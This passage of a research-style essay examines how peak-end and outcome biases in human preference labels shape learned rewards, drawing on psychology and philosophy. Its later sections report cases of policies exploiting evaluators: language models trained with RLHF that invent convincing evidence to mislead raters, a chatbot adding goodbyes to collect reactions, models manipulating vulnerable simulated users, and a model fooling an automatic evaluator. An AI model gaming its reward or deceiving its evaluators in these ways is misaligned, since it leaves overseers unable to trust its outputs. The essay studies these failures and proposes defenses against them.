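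These gains show that the marked frames were useful for navigation, but not that the frames influenced anyone's preferences, because the crowdworkers marked single videos instead of explaining a choice between two. The instructions also told them to look mainly for key movements and turns. Yuan and colleagues did not collect key frames for the tasks on which they fitted their transformer, such as the ant robot's mazes. Collecting key frames and preference labels for the same clips would have allowed a direct comparison.

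The most detailed evidence about people's reasons comes from interviews. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from a table to a bin. Afterwards, the participants watched a recording of their screen and described what they had been thinking. All named safety or efficiency as their top priority, and most considered their criteria in a fixed order of importance.

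Some of these criteria concern a single moment, such as a collision. Others, including speed, path length and smoothness, describe the whole trajectory, so no set of high-weight moments could fully explain a choice based on them. The criteria also changed during the session. One participant first thought the robot must not knock the can over. After seeing it push a can down and still pick it up, the participant gave collisions a different priority. A model that fits one set of weights to all of this person's labels would average over that change.

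Such reports can be unreliable because people do not always know what influenced them, as the outcome bias of Baron and Hershey's students showed. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study also overlooked less noticeable details, and an interview about their reasons would not reveal those details.

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) proposes asking people to mark the steps that mattered each time they choose between two clips, which is the most direct of the four kinds of record. The method measures how much the reward model's output changes when each step's state and action change slightly, and trains the model to be most sensitive at the marked steps. A further penalty keeps the number of important steps small. In three simulated walking and running tasks with 700 comparisons each, the marks could speed up learning.

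A program supplied both the choices and the marks, so the experiment doesn't show which steps people would mark. Karalus also uses the marks to shape the model during training. Testing a model's attention weights would require keeping the marks out of training and then checking whether the weights match them. *PREDILECT* (2024) collects written comments along with preferences, and these could be used for the same test if they mention particular moments.

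### Editing the decisive moments

Agreement between weights and human marks would still be a correlation. A stronger test would change the high-weight moments and see whether people change their choices:

1. Train the model on one set of labels, then use it to compute weights for new pairs of clips.
2. In one clip of each pair, find the half-second with the highest total weight. Find two other half-seconds for comparison, one with low weights and one chosen at random.
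3. Make three edited versions of the clip, each replacing one of these stretches with ordinary behaviour.
4. Show the original pair and the edited pairs to different groups of people, so that nobody remembers the other versions. Give the same pairs to the model.

Removing a moment by cutting out its frames would shorten the clip and leave a visible jump, and covering a flip with a blank screen would not hide the robot lying on its back afterwards. In a simulator, a program could restart the robot just before the moment and search for other actions that lead to nearly the same later state. This would work if the robot recovers, as it might from a stumble or a wrong turn. A flip changes everything that follows, so removing it would test the flip and its consequences together.

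The low-weight stretches should contain about as much movement as the high-weight ones. Otherwise, the high-weight edits might affect people more simply because they are easier to see. Giving the edited clips to the model as well separates the two main doubts about the weights:

| | High-weight edits change people's choices more than low-weight edits | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| **They change the model's predictions more** | The weights mark moments that both people and the model use | The model uses moments that people don't |
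| **They do not** | People use these moments, but the weights don't drive the model's predictions | The weights mark moments that neither uses |

Suppose 75% of people prefer the original clip to its rival, 70% still prefer it after a low-weight edit, and 60% still prefer it after a high-weight edit. Researchers would need about 350 judgments of each edit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two. Including the original pairs and the random edits brings the total to about 1,400 judgments, which would take one to two hours at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors. The real number would be somewhat higher because several people's judgments of the same pair are not independent.

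Another group could mark the moments they consider decisive, and researchers could edit those too. This group should not take part in the comparisons, since drawing attention to a moment can change how someone judges it. Lyu and colleagues built a labelling tool that highlights unusual features and key frames, and its users noticed more relevant details than people with an ordinary interface. If editing the marked moments changed choices much more than editing the high-weight moments, asking people would be a better way to learn what they judged by than reading the model's weights.

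## Whether the learned reward should keep people's heuristics

A model that accurately predicts people's labels describes how they judge clips, including any habit of giving extra weight to peaks or endings. Whether an agent should pursue whatever raises those judgments is a separate question.

Suppose a robot carries a tray of glasses to a table in four steps. If it walks steadily, every step is worth 2. If it hurries, it stumbles at the second step but has time to set the glasses down very well. A viewer scores each clip by averaging the mean step value and the value of the last step.

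| | Step values | Sum | Mean | Last step | Viewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stumble, then fine finish | 2, −4, 2, 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, this viewer chooses the stumbling clip 85% of the time. A designer who has worked out the viewer's rule and the step values can use the rule just to interpret the labels, then train the robot on the plain sum, and the robot walks steadily. If the designer trains it on the viewer's whole score instead, it hurries and stumbles. Neither score rewards the stumble itself, since a steady walk with a fine finish would score higher than both clips on either measure.

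Preference Transformer discards the importance weights before training the policy, while Early and colleagues train the policy on the whole history-dependent reward. They note that their model's hidden state may encode biases that "corrupt" people's feedback, but their method would also pass those biases on to the agent.

If the choice model leaves out the heuristic, the learned reward will still reflect it. To match the 85%, an additive model has to give the stumbling clip a total 1.75 higher than the steady one, for example by raising the value of the fine finish from 6 to 9.75. The robot then hurries, although nobody decided that endings should count for more.

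Whether to keep the heuristic depends on why the viewer favours the finish. The viewer may be misremembering an episode whose value is additive, or may have a real preference about how the episode unfolds. The judgement could also reflect information missing from the state description, such as a child who ran in front of the robot and made it stumble.

### A memory error

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes the strongest case that these heuristics are errors. It separates several meanings of "utility". *Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels, *remembered utility* is how someone rates the episode afterwards, and *decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. In one example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock each time, so he is indifferent between the toasters,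 although his experiences with them are very different.

*Total utility* is their standard for what an episode was really worth. They derive it from three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its value.
2. Improving a moment never makes the whole episode worse.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

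With a technical condition on continuity, these axioms imply that episodes rank by

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. This is the additive model in continuous time, and the order of the moments makes no difference to it.

People's own judgments give some support to this standard. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe unpublished experiments in which people read descriptions of a painful episode and of the same episode with extra, milder pain, then chose between them. They almost always rejected the extra pain, whereas Varey and Kahneman's participants, who judged such episodes one at a time, had mostly followed the peak-end rule. A rule that people abandon once they see its consequences is unlikely to reflect what they really want. However, practice does not seem to stop people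 from following the rule. In another experiment, listeners tended to choose ten seconds of loud noise followed by four quieter seconds over the ten seconds alone, and this persisted over ten decisions.

The theory applies only where we have separately judged that experience is the right criterion. Someone watching a robot doesn't experience its steps, so a designer must first specify what should be summed. For the robot carrying a tray, broken glasses and spilled water add up regardless of how anyone remembers the trip, so it is plausible to treat people's heuristics as errors. This is less plausible for a robot that dances for an audience.

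### A preference about the whole episode

People also care about order when they plan ahead and have nothing to remember yet. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 students to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. Of the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when the choice was about the order of the two dinners, 57% put the French dinner second.

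No fixed weights on the two dates can explain both answers. A student who wants the French dinner sooner gives the earlier date more weight, and so should always put the better dinner first. At least 37% of the 82 students therefore gave answers inconsistent with the weighted sum.

This pattern could have several causes. People enjoy looking forward to good things, and they judge each event against what they have become used to, so an improving series feels like a run of gains. Loewenstein and Prelec also mention recency, which could matter if people imagine looking back on the whole sequence.

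Some of these causes are compatible with adding up experience. If anticipation is pleasant, saving the French dinner for last adds pleasant moments to the total. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept that outcomes cannot simply be added up, because a strenuous afternoon walk is worth less after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. They expect the instant utility of each moment to already reflect the effects of what came before it.

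The preference for improvement also depends on whether people see the events as a single sequence. Of 48 museum visitors planning two weekend trips, 90% would visit an unpleasant aunt before their friends if the trips were a week apart, but only 52% would if they were six months apart. A clip presents its moments as one short sequence, the setting where this preference is strongest.

Anticipation cannot explain away the argument in *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991). Velleman imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One rises from a deprived childhood to a happy old age, and the other declines from a happy childhood to a miserable old age. He thinks most people would judge the rising life better. If so, the value of a life is not the sum of its momentary well-being.

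Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Someone might have ten troubled years of marriage, then find happiness either with a new partner or because the first marriage matured. The two lives could be equally good at every moment, but in the second, the bad years helped bring about the good ones. On this view, timing alone matters much less. Velleman suspects that a politician offered ten successful years, and told nothing else about his life, would not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties.

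The theorem about total utility cannot refute this argument, because its third axiom already assumes that the value of one part doesn't depend on the others. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, tries to reconcile the two views by letting relations between events count towards well-being at each moment. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, objects that later events would then change how well someone was doing earlier. In his example, an athlete wins a trophy and loses all their friends a year later by boasting about it. It seems odd to say that losing their friends made them worse off at the moment they received the trophy. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments.

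A reward model can avoid Brown's difficulty by crediting the later step. If a recovery redeems a stumble, the model adds the extra reward to the recovery and leaves the stumble's value unchanged. This only settles which step the reward is assigned to, but that is enough for training a policy.

Velleman's argument gives limited support to the viewer of the tray, whose rule rewards a good finish whatever led to it. On his account, the finish would redeem the stumble only if the two were connected, for example if the robot learned from the stumble that the floor was slippery. His claim is also about people's lives, so it applies more easily to a robot tutor, whose pupil may value having struggled before succeeding, than to a robot waiter.

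### Good reasons to consider the past

The viewer may have excused the stumble because the robot was avoiding a child, not because of a memory error or a special concern for endings. In that case, adding the child to the state fixes the problem. The robot can then learn to swerve for children and walk steadily in an empty corridor. Training on the whole score without this information could teach it to hurry even when nobody is in the way.

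A reward may also need to depend on history because it combines several objectives. *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022) and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) prove this for objectives that discount the future at different rates.

For example, suppose someone chooses every day between rest, worth 10 to an objective with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 8 to an objective with a factor of 0.9. Rest is worth more today. But seen from today, tomorrow's rest is worth 5 and tomorrow's work 7.2, so the best plan is to rest today and work tomorrow. If the person instead applies the original values again each day, they will always rest and never do the work.

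To carry out the plan, the person must remember how far each objective has already been discounted, so the combined reward depends on the past even though each objective's own reward does not. Pitis shows that remembering one extra number per objective is enough.

The proof assumes that the objectives and the combined agent all rank gambles consistently, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility require. It also assumes that the combined agent is indifferent between any two options that every objective ranks equally, that it sticks to plans it preferred at the start, and that some technical conditions hold. If all the discount factors are equal, the problem disappears.

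*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* reaches the related conclusion that a single Markovian reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives. History-dependence alone is therefore not a sign of irrationality. But these results don't justify favouring peaks or endings, and different discount rates can have little effect within a short clip. In the example, the weight of work relative to rest grows by 80% in a day but by only about 0.002% in three seconds.

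### Why choices alone cannot decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a reward R combined with a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's complete policy π still knows only that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward, some planner satisfies this equation. For example, a perfectly rational person with one reward behaves just like a perfectly self-defeating person with the opposite reward.

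Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and simply follows π. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to the program's length.

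The same argument applies to labels, with the viewer's rule for scoring clips in place of the planner. In the tray example, the viewer may value the steps at 2, −4, 2 and 6 but overweight the last one, or may correctly add up history-dependent rewards that total 3.75. Both explanations predict the same choice in every comparison, but they differ on whether the emphasis on the finish is a mistake or part of what the viewer wants.

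Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or a reasonable decision, and that observation alone cannot supply them. A weak assumption, such as that people don't want robots to fall, rules out the reversed explanation. It does not help decide between the two explanations of the tray labels, because both are sensible.

### When the bias is known or misjudged

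If a designer decides that the heuristic is an error, they still have to recover the reward behind it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this problem with simulated people whose true rewards they knew. They gave each simulated person a particular planning bias, then used a program to estimate the reward from that person's behaviour. One bias, based on duration neglect, was to aim for the highest single reward along a trajectory instead of the largest sum.

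When the program knew the exact bias, it could often infer the reward more easily from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. In small random environments, with enough data and the best setting for each type of bias, this was true of every type except one modelled on loss aversion. Biased behaviour can be more informative because it can vary more with the reward. In one grid world, a rational person always takes a detour to the larger of two prizes, so the choice doesn't show whether the smaller one has any value. A short-sighted person heads for the smaller prize if it is worth something.

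When the program instead treated biased people as rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it was given the right type of bias, even without the strength of that bias.

These results support modelling a heuristic at least roughly, if it is an error. They cannot show that it is an error, because Chan and colleagues defined the true reward as a sum. Their simulated people also acted in the environment rather than comparing clips, so the effects may not be the same size for preference labels.

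### Asking people again

Evidence about how someone decided can help explain a choice that is ambiguous on its own. Researchers could show the tray viewer both clips again with a timeline that marks the stumble and the finish, then ask whether the viewer stands by the choice and why. Many viewers whose original choice was a memory error should switch to the steady walk. Those with a real preference should keep their choice and cite how the run unfolded. Viewers who were using missing information should mention the child.

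A control group should answer twice without the timeline, since some people change their answers anyway. The timeline could also push people toward adding up moments, so other groups should hear an argument for counting every moment equally or for judging the run as a whole. A choice that people keep after hearing either argument is better evidence of a real preference than one they keep only after hearing the argument in its favour.

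People may endorse different rewards even after equally careful reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The two groups in the outcome-bias studies also disagreed about whether outcomes should count.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how good or bad it was on average. In the tray example, researchers could ask how long the robot was unsteady and how serious that was. If the answers conflict with the viewer's label, it is worth asking about that pair again. Designers can save effort by concentrating on cases where maximising the sum and maximising the whole score lead to different behaviour.

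Removing a heuristic from the reward still overrules the viewer's stated choice. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that people's errors weaken the claim that they know what is good for them, but that freedom and the risk of abuse of power remain reasons not to interfere. A designer could respect both points by letting the robot's owner compare the two trained policies over a hundred trips, with a count of the broken glasses so the decision doesn't depend on memory.

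## Policies that exploit salient moments and endings

Training a robot on a viewer's whole score is risky, even if the designer has good reasons to keep the viewer's heuristics, because training searches for any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that nobody considered when choosing the scoring rule. A policy *exploits* an evaluator when it raises the evaluator's score without doing more of what the evaluator wants.

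Suppose an agent can do up to 5 units of useful work in each of ten steps. The evaluator wants as much total work as possible, but scores an episode by averaging the work done in its peak step and its last step. If the agent does one unit in every step, the total is 10 and the score is 1. If it does nothing until the last step and then does five units, the total is 5 and the score is 5, so the episode with half as much work scores five times as high.

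An agent that worked at full strength throughout would do 50 units of work and also score 5. The rule therefore gives no credit for work in the first nine steps, though it doesn't reward idleness either. If work uses up anything the agent needs, such as battery charge, the best policy is to wait for the last step. This problem can arise even if the evaluator only partly follows the peak-end rule. An evaluator who gives the average step eight-ninths of the weight and the peak-end score one-ninth would rate the steady agent and the last-minute agent equally. Any more weight on the peak-end score would favour the last-minute agent.

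### Exploitation and noise

A noisy evaluator's errors don't consistently favour any kind of behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an evaluator who adds up the work prefers the steady agent 99% of the time, and a peak-end evaluator prefers the last-minute agent 98% of the time. If both answer at random in one comparison out of ten, these figures fall to 94% and 93%, so noise weakens the preferences without reversing them.

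More labels average out random noise, but if the evaluator follows a peak-end rule, they only teach the reward model that rule more precisely. In simulations for *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the policy learned more slowly when a larger share of the ratings was replaced with random ones. Enough noise can destroy the information altogether. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted half of the preference labels, picking the outputs that the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores still rose, so a rising score is not evidence that the outputs are improving.

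*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes wrongly rejecting a successful attempt, which mainly slows learning, from wrongly approving a failed one, which reinforces the failure. An evaluator that overrates good endings can wrongly approve failed attempts that end well, and a policy can learn to produce such attempts.

A policy can also exploit the reward model instead of the person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term *over-optimisation* for training on a substitute objective until performance on the true objective, which improves at first, gets worse. If a reward model wrongly predicts that people like a robot to wave, new labels on clips of waving robots will correct it. But new labels won't help if people really do prefer the last-minute agent, because the labels will repeat their mistake.

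Detecting this requires a measure of what the agent achieved as well as its score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* defines *deceptive inflation* as scoring higher than a reference policy while making the evaluator overestimate the behaviour more than the reference policy does. The definition concerns evaluators who see only part of the behaviour, but it also suits those who see all of it and weigh it unevenly. An evaluator who takes the peak-end score as the typical amount of work per step credits the last-minute agent with 50 units of work when it did 5, and the steady agent with the 10 it did.

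### Approval without better results

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about research by Christiano and colleagues, describes the best-known case. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Evaluators saw the scene from only one angle and could not judge depth, so the developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines as depth cues. An apparent grasp might impress people more at the end of a clip than in the middle, but the post reports no test of this.

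Later evidence comes mostly from language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from models of human judgment, and the reward for programs came from two simple tests chosen to imitate how people check code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the output was correct.

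Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Their comments suggest that this happened because the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and because the models' faulty programs passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. A striking invented statistic may have persuaded evaluators partly because it was salient, but Wen and colleagues did not vary salience or endings separately.

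Endings had a clearer role in a chatbot experiment at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a "Love" reaction, then trained the chatbot with different weights on that model. At the largest weight, users gave 28% more of these reactions, but the chatbot's score on a separate helpfulness measure fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

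This is the closest published case to a policy that exploits endings. Users tended to give hearts as they closed a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the policy learned to produce the kind of message that got hearts. Peak-end memory was not the cause, because nobody was rating a whole conversation from memory. The added goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If they were also twice as likely to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

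*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a similar "ending bias" in thumbs-up reactions. Users mostly gave them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the developers did not train directly on them. Users' depth of engagement still fell by 2.9% with one version of the chatbot, even though a reward model rated its responses above the previous version's 71% of the time. The developers blame over-optimisation of the reward model.

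That version also used far more emojis, which are salient in a message. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that raters and reward models tend to favour emojis, lists and bold text. But a salient feature can also spread without any evaluator rewarding it. When the chatbot's developers hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages.

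No published experiment seems to have shown a policy learning to exploit peak-end judgments, but people have designed material that does. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), researchers scripted two videos about robots, one with a positive peak and ending and one with a negative peak and ending. Participants watched a video and said how much of an extra 1,000 yen they would give to a robot with a low battery. They offered 512 yen on average after the positive video and 409 yen after the negative one. The positive video may also have been more pleasant on average, so the peak and ending may not explain the whole difference.

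A direct test would train one policy on people's ratings of whole episodes and another, with the same algorithm, on the measured amount of work. If the ratings were being exploited, only the first policy would shift its effort toward the peak or the end, and it would get higher ratings without doing more work. The second policy is needed because a learning algorithm can overvalue peaks by itself, as Veselý and colleagues found.

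### Prolonging a procedure to improve its memory

Doctors can exploit the peak-end rule deliberately. In the colonoscopy trial, the prolonged ending made patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant but added mild discomfort. If patients want less pain, prolonging the procedure fits the definition of exploitation, but the doctor is trying to make them more willing to return for a test that could save their lives.

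In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage weighs the arguments. The case in favour is that patients who return may get an earlier diagnosis and better treatment. Early treatment is also usually cheaper, which frees resources for others, and the largest gains could go to the groups that now attend least. The strength of this case depends on how many more patients return, which the trial left uncertain.

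Consent is the main difficulty. Patients would probably consider a few extra minutes of pain significant, so they cannot give informed consent unless the doctor tells them about the extra time. Telling them might remove the benefit, though nobody has tested this. A doctor who keeps quiet substitutes their own judgment for the patient's. Armitage denies that this is a mere nudge, because patients who don't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them.

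The duty to avoid harm raises another objection, since only the patient can say how bad the extra minutes are. The doctrine of double effect can permit an act with a foreseen harm if the harm is not the means to the benefit. Here the harm is the means, and there are other ways to encourage patients to return. Reducing pain at the worst moment would avoid much of the conflict, because it improves both the experience and the memory of it.

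The last-minute robot is harder to defend than the doctor, because its higher score brings the owner no later benefit. The argument about consent applies to both. Owners can decide whether to accept a robot that concentrates its effort where people notice it only if they know that it does this, which they can't learn from the ratings alone.

### Changing how people see and rate behaviour

Cutting clips at random points prevents a policy from exploiting endings, because the last step an evaluator will see is unpredictable. The policy can still exploit peaks. In the table, the evaluator sees three consecutive steps of a ten-step episode, and each of the eight possible clips is equally likely.

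| Policy | Total work | Peak-end score of whole episode | Average peak-end score of random clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit in every step | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 units in the last step only | 5 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 3 units in every step | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 units in steps 3, 6 and 9 | 15 | 2.5 | 3.44 |

With random clips, the last-minute agent scores below the steady one. But an agent that works hard on every third step has a peak in every clip, so it outscores an agent that does twice as much work.

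Short clips also lose context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were often easier to judge in Atari games. Longer clips were more useful for training per comparison but less useful per frame. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length, because with shorter clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening. They cut their clips from longer runs but did not test whether this reduced the influence of endings.

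A static view, such as a chart of the work done in each step, shows the whole trajectory at once. This should prevent recency effects, because no step is fresher in memory than another, and duration neglect, because the length is visible. Bewley and Lecue expected peak-end effects in videos rather than static plots, which fits the psychological study that found no such effect with graphs. But a tall spike might still attract attention. A chart also leaves out whatever its designer did not think to measure. For example, a chart of the hand's position might not have revealed the false grasp.

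People can instead rate each moment as they watch, and a program can add up the ratings. This prevents duration neglect and any extra weight that memory gives to peaks and endings. The ratings have to come at fixed times, because the chatbot users who chose when to react mostly did so at the end.

Ratings given during viewing have a different weakness, because they can depend on earlier behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog whose behaviour was programmed in advance. Workers who had seen the dog behave badly tended to praise its next performance, while those who had seen it do better tended to criticise that performance. A policy could exploit this by behaving badly and then improving. Constant rating is also tiring and may distract people from the behaviour.

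Using several evaluators reduces noise and the influence of one person's quirks, but it does not protect against a heuristic that most of them share. If each of five people independently has a 30% chance of choosing the worse clip, the majority chooses it 16% of the time, but if a shared heuristic raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority chooses it 84% of the time. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so a majority vote would probably not have solved the problem.

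Extra evaluators may not improve the training labels much either. In *CharacterFlywheel*, reward models trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed were about as accurate as models trained on one annotator's label per pair. The pairs with full agreement were more useful for testing the models. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several ratings of each item to forecast when further optimisation will stop raising human ratings. This forecast could help detect a faulty reward model, but not a bias in the ratings themselves.

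Having several people evaluate each conversation could help more when only a few people are vulnerable to manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. A second person rating the same conversation might have objected to the manipulation.

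Asking separate questions about process and result can block outcome bias if people answer the process question before they see the result. The clip could pause as the robot steps onto the ledge, so that people judge whether the choice was sensible before they see what happened. Asking both questions afterwards is less reliable, because people who say that outcomes shouldn't count still let them affect their ratings. People also can't be relied on to check their own earlier answers. When Wu secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, they didn't notice 91% of the swaps.

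*RLHS* (2025) provides evidence that asking people again once they know the results adds information. Participants rated an AI system's help immediately, then again after learning its consequences. Satisfaction fell sharply when the system had been trained on immediate feedback. A system trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account scored higher on the second rating, 3.71 against 2.65. Later feedback corrects approval given too early, but rewarding results alone could again reward luck. Collecting two ratings also takes more time, and simulated consequences may be wrong.

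Having people mark individual steps is another way to ask about process, but their marks might also favour peaks and endings. Karalus tested marks on individual steps alongside several kinds of simulated labelling error.

An evaluator doesn't need to judge results that a program can measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to make an automatic evaluator answer "yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. That evaluator was a model, not a person, but a similar check on the ten-step agent would take little effort. A program could count the units of work in a random sample of episodes, and the count would replace the evaluator's score.
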